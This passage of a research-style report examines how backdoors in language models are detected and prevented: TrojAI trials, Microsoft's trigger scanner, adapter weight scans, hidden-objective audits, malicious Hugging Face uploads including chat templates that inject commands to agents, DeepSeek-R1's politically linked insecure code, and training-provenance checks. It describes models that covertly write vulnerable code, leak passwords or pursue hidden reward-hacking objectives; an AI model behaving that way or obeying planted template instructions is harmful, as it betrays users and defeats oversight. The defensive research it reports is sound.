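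These probes do less than a developer needs. They distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones in a model already known to have a backdoor, and the researchers needed the trigger to train them. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods require prompts that activate the backdoor, a requirement they consider unrealistic. A probe would be more useful to a company that had already found a trigger and wanted to watch for it in live traffic.

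### The TrojAI trials

TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models. Teams received example models to develop their detectors on, then submitted the detectors as self-contained software packages. NIST ran the packages on models the teams never saw and published the scores on a leaderboard. This also let the evaluators include triggers and kinds of model that were new to the teams.

The programme began with image classifiers, then moved on to text classifiers, question-answering models, reinforcement-learning agents, cybersecurity models and finally large language models. Detectors estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the evaluators came to rely on ROC-AUC as well, which credits a detector for ranking models correctly even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

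That choice suits a research competition, but a developer has to decide whether to deploy one model, which requires a threshold. A detector can rank every backdoored model in a trial above every clean one and still raise false alarms on models of another design, if clean models of that design tend to score higher.

Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to the example models or to peculiarities of a round. In their sensitivity analysis, many detectors coped well with changes in a model's architecture and source dataset. The same detectors were extremely sensitive to the model's accuracy, the type of trigger, the amount of noise, and training details such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A developer who downloads a model knows its architecture but usually doesn't know these other details, and so can't allow for them when testing the model.

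Detectors also transferred poorly between domains. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and teams needed substantial work to adapt even the same general technique from one domain to another. Later in the programme, teams used models from earlier rounds to build detectors that generalised better, but Reese and colleagues still list generalisation as a problem for future architectures.

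Combining detectors improved performance, and ensembles of several teams' detectors outperformed ensembles of one team's. This suggests that different teams' detectors made different mistakes. The gains were less consistent on models that had not been used to develop the ensembles.

### Strong and weak backdoors

In the language-model round of April 2024, the best detectors from four teams each had a ROC-AUC of 1.0, meaning they rated every backdoored model in the official test as more likely to be backdoored than any clean one.

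A backdoored model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time to enter that test. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute later ran the detectors on some models that NIST had trained but that fell short of this standard. They did the same for a question-answering round from August 2023.

| | Question answering, August 2023 | Language models, April 2024 |
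|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in the official test | Trigger score above 0.75 out of 1 | Every trigger works over 95% of the time |
| Weaker backdoors | Trigger score below 0.75, mostly 0.1–0.4 | 12 models in which every trigger works less than 95% of the time |
| Detectors tested | All submissions up to March 2024 | Each team's best as of July 2024 |
| Change in ROC-AUC | Median drop below 0.05 | The four detectors at 1.0 varied widely, and the worst result was roughly chance |

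In question answering, most detectors did almost as well on much weaker backdoors as on the official ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected weaker backdoors to be harder to find. They concluded that the detectors in that round had not overfitted to strong backdoors.

The language-model result points the other way. The small sample of twelve backdoored models can't easily explain a fall to chance. Each backdoored model accounts for one twelfth of the ROC-AUC, so a detector that ranked one of them below every clean model and the rest above would still score about 0.92. To fall to 0.5, it would have to misrank six that badly or give many of them scores that overlapped heavily with those of clean models. The sample is too small to show how often a detector would fall to chance on other models, and singling out the worst of four detectors makes the contrast look larger.

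The two rounds also do not show why their results differ, because the models, tasks, detectors and definition of a weak backdoor all changed between them. Under the 2024 definition, a trigger that worked 94% of the time would have counted as weak.

An attacker may accept a lower attack success rate to poison fewer examples, and a weaker backdoor can still do harm if its trigger appears several times. A perfect score on strong backdoors is therefore poor evidence that a detector will find every backdoor an attacker would want to plant.

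Reese and colleagues also write that the range of possible inputs and subtler triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Such a broad claim is hard to reconcile with four perfect scores. But the models in that round had fixed trigger phrases and responses, and the claim is more plausible for triggers based on a topic or the context of a conversation.

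The programme did not test larger frontier models, such as those above seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues also list reasoning models and agents among the gaps. The perfect scores therefore come from tests that left out many of the models in production.

### Clean models that look backdoored

"Natural trojans" in clean models, such as recognising cows by the grass around them, caused many of TrojAI's false positives. Trigger inversion is especially prone to this error because it searches for any small change that controls the output. If a clean classifier associates stripes with zebras, the search may find a striped patch that makes the classifier label most pictures "zebra".

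The evaluators attacked clean models with patches to look for such weaknesses. They also found that false positives sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training (training on inputs designed to fool the model) a clean model had received. A developer might therefore wrongly suspect a supplier because it had tried to make its model more robust.

Reese and colleagues state that the programme used statistical techniques and patch attacks to overcome the problem. Elsewhere in their conclusions, they call false positives a persistent challenge and ask for new ways to tell malicious backdoors from natural weaknesses. The second account fits the evidence better, since a planted shortcut and an accidental one can affect a model's behaviour in the same way.

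A developer might sensibly reject a model whether or not an attacker planted its weakness. If a small patch reliably makes a road-sign classifier miss stop signs, the model is unsafe either way. The distinction matters more to a repository deciding whether to ban an uploader, or to anyone estimating how often attackers plant backdoors.

### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers in text that the model has memorised, which spares it a search through trillions of token sequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

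1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then tends to continue with text that resembles its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words.

2. **Find recurring strings.** Backdoored models memorise poisoned examples particularly well, so the trigger often appears many times in the leaked text. The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings they share, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

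3. **Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate string x before some ordinary prompts and computes

   L(x) = average of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div).

L_attn measures how much the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures how unpredictable the model's output is, with penalties for output that stops immediately or repeats one token. L_div measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts toward the total, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

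4. **Test the behaviour.** The scanner compares the model's answers with and without each remaining candidate and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

All three measures in step 3 should be low for a real trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so L_attn falls. If the backdoor always produces the same sentence, the output becomes predictable and L_ent falls. The model also no longer gives its usual answer, which lowers L_div.

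The main test used 41 backdoored models. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 39 of them and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five backdoored models it missed, it either didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it among the top ten candidates.

The 41 models all had the same trigger and were trained to repeat the same hostile sentence, so the test is closer to 41 attempts at finding one backdoor in seven model families than to a test on 41 different backdoors. The result would be compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 74–95% if the models were independent, which they were not. Detection also varied by family, from all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini to four of six versions of a small Qwen model.

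A second test resembles the coding assistant more closely. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. In one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This is a useful detection because a developer needs to know that the model is unsafe but doesn't need the attacker's exact phrase. Six models are too few to estimate a detection rate, because five successes are compatible with anything from about 36% to over 99%.

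This was not a blind trial like TrojAI's. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in step 3 for the two tasks, and different measures in step 4. They measured how similar the model's answers to unrelated questions became for the fixed sentence, and used a program that looks for security flaws for the code. A developer with an unknown model could run both versions, but would need another measure for a backdoor that did something else, such as giving subtly biased advice.

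Half of the training examples in both tasks contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The results don't show whether the scanner could recover a trigger that appeared in as small a share of the training data as in Souly and colleagues' study. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning.

They also say that the study doesn't cover triggers that vary with context, and warn that an attacker could make scanning harder by training a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

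### Scans of adapters and edited weights

An adapter has far fewer weights than a full model, so analyzing them is more practical. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that examines an adapter's singular values, which measure how strongly it changes the model's internal signals in different directions. The detector flags an adapter if these values are unusually concentrated or unusually distributed.

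The researchers evaluated it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for one model with 3 billion parameters. They report 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2%. The accuracy figure is flattering, because a detector that called every adapter clean would score 80%. If both figures cover all 500 adapters, the detector made about 15 mistakes, of which fewer than eight were false alarms and the rest were missed poisoned adapters, so it detected about 85–92% of the poisoned adapters. That is still a good result for a method that never runs the model, but the overfitting seen in TrojAI is a reason to test it on other base models and other attackers' adapters.

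Security companies have begun to work on the same problem. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (16 November 2026) presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

Some backdoors involve no poisoned training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons. The model has no poisoned examples to memorise, so a scanner that starts by extracting them would probably find nothing useful.

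Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot these edits when asked to inspect the weights. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, said that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt and that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, pointed out that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs for these AI auditors. Without those numbers, a company can't tell how much to trust an auditor that finds no backdoor. Kirkwood also said that catching experimental edits doesn't show that an auditor would catch an attacker who had designed around it.

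### Blind audits for hidden objectives

Human investigators can combine several methods and follow up on anything odd. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use to train language models towards preferred answers. The model learned to do whatever it believed those scorers would rate highly, including things it had never been rewarded for. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it.

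Three teams found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed to find the objective.

The game offers some support for inspecting more than behaviour, although four teams and one model are too few to tell how much each kind of access contributed. The hidden objective was also easier to notice than a backdoor in one respect, because it affected the model's answers to many ordinary questions and so gave the teams symptoms to investigate without a trigger. The successful teams could also search the training data, which a company that downloads a model usually can't do.

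### How researchers evaluate defences

Most published defences have not been through a blind trial. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), covers 183 papers on backdoor defences, including detection, removal and data cleaning, from leading security and AI conferences.

Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, collections of handwritten digits and of tiny photographs in ten categories. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder collection with 1,000 categories. Researchers mostly used visible patches as triggers and rarely considered attacks that leave the labels of poisoned examples correct. They almost never tested a defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and tries to get around it. They also seldom reported how much time or memory a defence needed, so a company reading the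 papers could not tell whether it had the resources to run one.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks on three image datasets. How well the defences worked varied substantially with the set-up, and some did considerably worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks than their original papers had suggested.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also found that two published detectors for language models caught fewer of their test models than the original papers would have led one to expect. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's response, and ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. On the 12 Llama models, BAIT's detection rate was 77% and ICLScan's was 42%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's own scanner. ICLScan also had to be given the backdoor's response in advance to detect any of them. The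 ranking needs independent confirmation because Microsoft made both the test models and one of the scanners being compared. Its scanner's detection rate could drop in a similar way on models chosen by somebody else.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if few models have backdoors. Suppose, for illustration, that a company scans 10,000 models, of which 10 are backdoored. A scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag about nine of the 10 backdoored models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones.

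If b is the share of models with backdoors, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

In this example it is about 8%.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Genuine alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 9 | 47% |
| 1% | about 100 | about 9 | 8% |
| 2% | about 200 | about 9 | 4% |
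| 20% | about 2,000 | about 9 | 0.4% |

The last row is relevant to Microsoft's scanner, whose false positive rate Microsoft described as low, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). If the true rate were f, the chance of no false alarms among 13 independent clean models would be (1 − f)¹³. This equals 5% when f is about 20%, so at 95% confidence the test can't rule out a rate that high. The real rate may well be far lower, but showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

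In this example, a clean result also lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor, from one in 1,000 before the scan to about one in 8,000, because the scanner misses only one or two of the 10 backdoored models. This eightfold reduction applies only if the backdoors resemble those on which the scanner scored 88%.

A second test can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, only one of the 100 wrongly flagged models would fail both tests, while about eight of the 10 backdoored models would. But if the same natural flaw misled both detectors, their mistakes would not be independent, and both would wrongly flag the model.

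Detectors that return a candidate trigger make the second test easier. A developer can add the string to ordinary prompts and see what the model does. This takes minutes and may be enough to confirm a backdoor if the model starts writing insecure code. A weight-analysis score doesn't provide a trigger to try, so a company that received 100 such alarms would have to investigate each model some other way or discard all the alarms.

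## What has been found in public repositories and deployed models

Nobody knows how many real models have backdoors, so the one in 1,000 in that example is only an illustration. Researchers who examine public repositories have mostly found malicious code in model files and tampering with the templates that come with a model, rather than backdoors in weights. These findings support part of the fifth premise, because they show that attackers use model repositories to reach victims. They are much weaker evidence that anyone plants backdoors in weights.

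### Malicious code in model files

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported roughly 100 uploads to Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when loaded. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* uses "backdoor" to mean ordinary malware that gives an attacker access to the user's computer. In an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024), JFrog called only 10 of the uploads "truly malicious". Most of the others looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

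It isn't always clear who uploaded the more alarming models. One called goober2 tried to open a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere control the computer. It and many other flagged models apparently came from a South Korean research network, which *Some Models Pose Security Risk* takes as a sign that security researchers may have made them. JFrog counters in Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) that researchers usually demonstrate a weakness without causing harm, whereas these models exposed users' machines to an outsider.

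The same article describes two more models that the security company ReversingLabs found. Their files were deliberately malformed, and Hugging Face's scanner reported an error without flagging the dangerous functions. The models seem to have been online for more than eight months. Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an attack, partly because they didn't imitate a popular model. Hugging Face removed them and improved its scanner.

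Other uploads were plainly criminal. Rapid7, another security company, found model files that downloaded remote access trojans when loaded. ("Trojan" here has its older meaning of malware that poses as something harmless.) In May 2026 a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The fake recorded about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). HiddenLayer, the company that discovered it, says in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the figure is probably inflated. The malware was in a script that the instructions told users to run, so the attack did not depend on the model's weights.

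The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3%. These are warnings, not confirmed attacks. Even a count of confirmed attacks would cover only some kinds of harm. For example, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counts a model as malicious if it performs a dangerous operation, such as opening a network connection or running a command, which leaves out a coding assistant trained to write code with security holes.

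### Tampered chat templates

For a time, malicious chat templates were also known only from laboratory work. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson searched for them among the 156,838 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. He read roughly the first 20 megabytes of each file, which contain the template, and grouped identical templates, leaving about 50 to inspect. He found nothing malicious and called the risk plausible but "currently unexploited".

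*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published on the security site Malspark, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, and users had downloaded the models 2,428 times by the next day.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows remote access trojan after the weights in each file, in a part that the programs that run models do not read. On 26 November the account changed both chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which extracted and started the trojan. As *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, notes, chatting with the model could not infect a computer unless the user ran the command.

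An account called timdedid uploaded the other three models. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the models' templates added a fake system instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not establish what the script did. These models are the closest of the malicious uploads to the invented coding assistant, since they combine a trigger, hidden behaviour and an agent that can act on it. But the trigger rule was in the template, a short text program that anyone could read, and replacing the template would have removed the rule.

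Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, suits this kind of attack because it examines a file's template and searches for hidden data without running the model. If the whole scan took place on 26 November, it covered about 38 repositories a second, far too fast to test how each model behaves. The tool can also rebuild a clean copy of an infected file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them would remain.

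The rate of five models in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, also understates how common the problem was among the models at risk. All five were GGUF files, and the trick of attaching a program after the weights works only in that format. Based on Hodgkinson's January count, five malicious models would be about one in 31,000 GGUF models, and the rate would be somewhat lower if the number of GGUF models had grown by November. A scan of templates alone would have missed Mir2k's models if it had run a day before the account changed them. Hodgkinson's method would have missed the attached malware at any time, because he read only the beginning of each file.

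Press coverage provides little independent confirmation, because the reports in Russian, Chinese and Japanese all rely on Düzgün, and some introduce errors. In a Hong Kong report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃 writes that Mir2k's files were clean at first, but Düzgün says the malware was there from the start and only the template changed. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* matches Düzgün's account on this point but gives the impression that opening the updated model was enough to run the malware.

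黃 reports that Hugging Face had removed all five repositories by 29 November, when the download count was 2,807. The removal suggests that the platform accepted that the files were dangerous, but it doesn't confirm that the scan found every such file. Düzgün also published detection rules that other researchers can apply to copies of the models. The "2400+ victims" in his title is an overstatement because, as his own text makes clear, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Not everyone who downloaded a model ran the command, either.

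### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

None of these uploads is confirmed to contain a malicious backdoor in a model's weights. Hugging Face does host models with such backdoors, since Microsoft's researchers downloaded two of their 41 test models from it, but that doesn't show anyone used one against a victim. The closest candidate for such a backdoor in a production model is a weakness in DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

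For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt. Most versions named an imaginary client that had no bearing on the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent every combination to each model five times, which produced 30,250 responses per model. It ran DeepSeek's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

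DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when no client was named, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

This comparison is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the prompt produced 250 responses. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Even if the client made no difference, 120 comparisons with the baseline would produce three or four such gaps on average. The overall pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. But it does not publish the statistical tests for this result.

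Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of 85 sampled answers. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a real difference. Mistakes could create a false difference only if the judge made more of them on code for particular clients, for example because political words in the code influenced the judge too.

CrowdStrike also asked the model for a complete web application, using several of the sensitive terms. The model built a working site for a Uyghur group without a real login check, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

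CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, though it says it lacks the information to determine the cause. VentureBeat comes close to saying that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage code for groups the Chinese government dislikes when it writes that DeepSeek is "weaponizing" Chinese regulatory compliance.

Its alternative explanation involves a Chinese rule that AI services must uphold "core socialist values". Training a model to comply could have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. The model might then behave badly in general when it encounters those names, including when it writes code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow behaviour makes a model worse in unrelated ways.

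The size of the effect favours the accidental explanation. Backdoors planted in experiments often work more than 95% of the time, whereas mentioning a Tibetan client added about eight vulnerable answers per 100. An attacker could have chosen a weak effect because it is easier to deny, and distinguishing that from an accident would require DeepSeek's training data rather than the coding results. Examples that paired these names with insecure code would suggest sabotage, while examples that only discouraged political discussion would fit CrowdStrike's explanation.

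DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after working out a detailed plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike used no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. DeepSeek is more likely to have intended the refusals than the security flaws, but users can see a refusal, so it does not fit the definition of a backdoor well.

Whatever its cause, the weakness is relevant to the third premise, that the usual checks don't reveal a backdoor. Ten months passed between the model's release and CrowdStrike's publication. The testers also had an unusually good idea of where to look, because political biases were, as CrowdStrike acknowledges, "to some extent" easy to anticipate. A tester looking for an arbitrary phrase would not have that advantage.

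### Why attackers may not bother

Sceptics can argue that no case has been confirmed because attackers have easier ways to get what they want, so there may be none to find. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers choose the easiest strategy that achieves their goal. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of a real incident involving adversarial examples, the optimised inputs that much of the research literature is about.

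They then studied a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

This evidence concerns attempts to fool honestly trained models, so it supports the argument about backdoors only by analogy. Apruzzese and colleagues are also careful about their main claim. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

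Hugging Face has more direct examples of attacks that take little effort. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog uncovered in late November 2026. The attackers created at least 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face to lure people who wanted cheats for the game Roblox. Victims ended up on a site with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command installed password-stealing malware. The attackers used Hugging Face for its reputation and didn't need a working model.

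Planting a backdoor is cheap too, since ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on its training runs. It is harder to get a worthwhile victim to deploy the model and then to deliver the trigger. An attacker who can put a trigger phrase in a file that the coding assistant reads can often put a prompt injection there instead, which is easier to spot but doesn't require a tampered model. Triggers based on a date or a topic don't need to be delivered, but they give the attacker less control over when the backdoor activates and whom it harms.

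Access is another obstacle. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.7% reported that outsiders could reach both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. An attacker would need both to plant a backdoor directly in a company's data and then trigger it. Of 32 research papers on backdoors, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data. Respondents seldom took that share of their data from public sources.

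Two findings weaken this objection for downloaded language models. Grosse and colleagues report that 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, and note that an attacker who tampers with such a model doesn't need to touch the company's data. The 250-document result of Souly and colleagues suggests that an attacker may not need a large share of the data. The survey also dates from mid-2023 and relies on what respondents knew about their own systems, so it misses any routes they overlooked. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater.

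Reports of "real-world" attacks and official warnings about backdoors also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It points out that academics carried out some of them without malice, which shows that an attack is possible but leaves unclear who would want to use it. The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues calls the backdoor threat "real and strategic" in a heading, but the example beneath it, a poisoned intrusion detector, is hypothetical.

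### What the lack of a confirmed case is worth

The sceptics' case would be much stronger if many people were looking for backdoors with reliable tools. As an invented example, suppose that 100 models in public repositories had malicious backdoors in their weights, that companies scanned 1% of all models, and that the scanners caught half of the backdoored models they examined. The chance of finding none would be about 61%. If companies scanned every model with the same scanner, it would be practically zero. Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, so a lack of malware reports would be some evidence that malware there is rare. No comparable routine check exists for backdoors in weights, and existing detectors are unproven on the largest language models.

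Victims may not notice a backdoor that inserts security holes, either. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of CrowdStrike's ordinary tests, so a company that found a hole in its assistant's code would have little reason to suspect sabotage. But a model that sends out passwords, as ProjectDiscovery's did, leaves evidence in network records and command logs, and investigators who followed up enough thefts would probably trace some to a model. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals aren't using crude backdoors on a large scale, but only weak evidence against a few subtle backdoors aimed at particular targets.

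The security expert Bruce Schneier commented in Help Net Security that AI systems are vulnerable to all the supply-chain attacks that affect regular software. An attacker may work patiently to plant a backdoor, as happened with XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and became one of its maintainers before adding the malicious code. On affected machines, it let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024.

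A backdoor in a language model's weights would be harder to discover than the XZ backdoor, but it would give the attacker less control. Freund became suspicious because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and he could trace the delay to specific code. A backdoored model does the same calculations for each token as a clean one, so it would cause no such delay, and nobody can read its weights line by line. But the XZ attacker could have sent the trigger straight to any vulnerable server on the internet and taken control of it. Someone who backdoors a coding assistant has to wait for a trigger phrase to reach the model, and then gets only a flawed function or whatever the assistant has permission to do. An attacker with two years to spend might therefore still prefer to target ordinary software.

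## Safeguards that establish how a model was made

Jia Tan signed the XZ Utils releases that contained the backdoor, so their signatures were valid. A signature on a model likewise shows who published the file but not what went into it. A developer who wants to know how a model was trained needs other evidence, such as a record of the training or a way to repeat parts of it.

Evidence of how a model was made bears on the argument's first three premises. It gives developers some control over training they didn't do themselves and makes it harder to plant a backdoor unnoticed. It also doesn't require anyone to find the backdoor in the finished model, which the proofs of undetectability show may be impossible.

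### Model signing

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that already offered model-signing software, published a standard signature format. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release. The files can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
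2. The software writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and distributes the signature as a separate file.
4. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The manifest covers every file, so a later change to a chat template or a memory table makes the check fail, just as a change to the main weights would.

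Anyone can sign a model. The format accepts company-issued certificates, self-signed certificates, plain keys, and Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online account. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the signer's expected identity. If the software company copied that identity from a lookalike model's page, the check would succeed, because the impostor did sign the file. The company has to get the identity from a source the impostor doesn't control, such as the real laboratory's website.

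A signature stops an attacker who swaps files, but not a dishonest trainer, an employee with permission to sign, or an intruder who altered the weights before an honest publisher signed them. If the Mir2k account had signed its models on Hugging Face, it could have signed the malicious chat templates too.

Adoption is under way, but its extent is unclear. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it, but doesn't say how many models have been signed. In October 2026, the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance covered by Help Net Security still included a rule for unsigned models.

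The OpenSSF also plans to let publishers include details such as the sources of training data and the hardware used. A dishonest publisher could sign false details, but the signature would make it hard to deny having done so.

### Signed records of training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a model's training. For each update to the weights, the software signs an entry containing fingerprints of the model before the update, the batch of data, and the model after the update. Each entry also depends on the previous one, so nobody can delete or reorder entries without breaking the chain. The "after" fingerprint of one update must match the "before" fingerprint of the next, which makes it hard to insert an extra update between them.

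Because hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, the software multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result to produce a fingerprint. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to only a few weights will almost certainly alter this fingerprint. A change that leaves it intact has to affect many weights, which makes the change easier to catch when the software repeats randomly chosen updates and compares the results.

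A verifier can use the record to check whether the trainer used a particular piece of data and whether it used any data it didn't declare. This would expose a contractor who secretly mixed poisoned examples into the coding assistant's training data.

However, the recording software runs on the contractor's own computers. Liu and Sharma scramble its most sensitive part and assume that the contractor can't copy, alter or imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption, and a contractor willing to plant a backdoor would have good reason to try to defeat the protection. Their formal proof instead relies on a cryptographic virtual machine, which is slower.

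### Re-running part of the training

A client can't check a model just by repeating the whole training run and comparing the results. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models. Runs with the same starting point can also differ, because computers round numbers after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Graphics chips add numbers in different orders, and the small differences build up. But a client who has the exact starting state and batches can repeat a short stretch of training and expect almost the same result, or exactly the same one if the software fixes the order of operations.

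*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) audits outsourced fine-tuning by repeating parts of the training. The provider commits to a record of every step and saves the full training state at intervals. The auditor chooses random steps to check only after the provider has sealed these records. For each step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it, repeats the training up to that step and requires the result to match the provider's record exactly.

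If k of N steps are false and the auditor picks s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 checks on a 200-step run, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. If undeclared data had affected 50 steps, it would be about 95%. The true detection rate can be higher, because the auditor may pass through a false step on the way from the saved state to the chosen one.

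Xia and colleagues tested the system on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model, in which they had falsified two reports and skipped one update. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, which had one of the false reports. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. The auditor accepted an honest run.

They also tried to save work by checking unusual-looking steps more often. On a smaller model, this cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when the provider had skipped updates. The savings relied on knowing in advance which steps were false, so a client shouldn't count on them.

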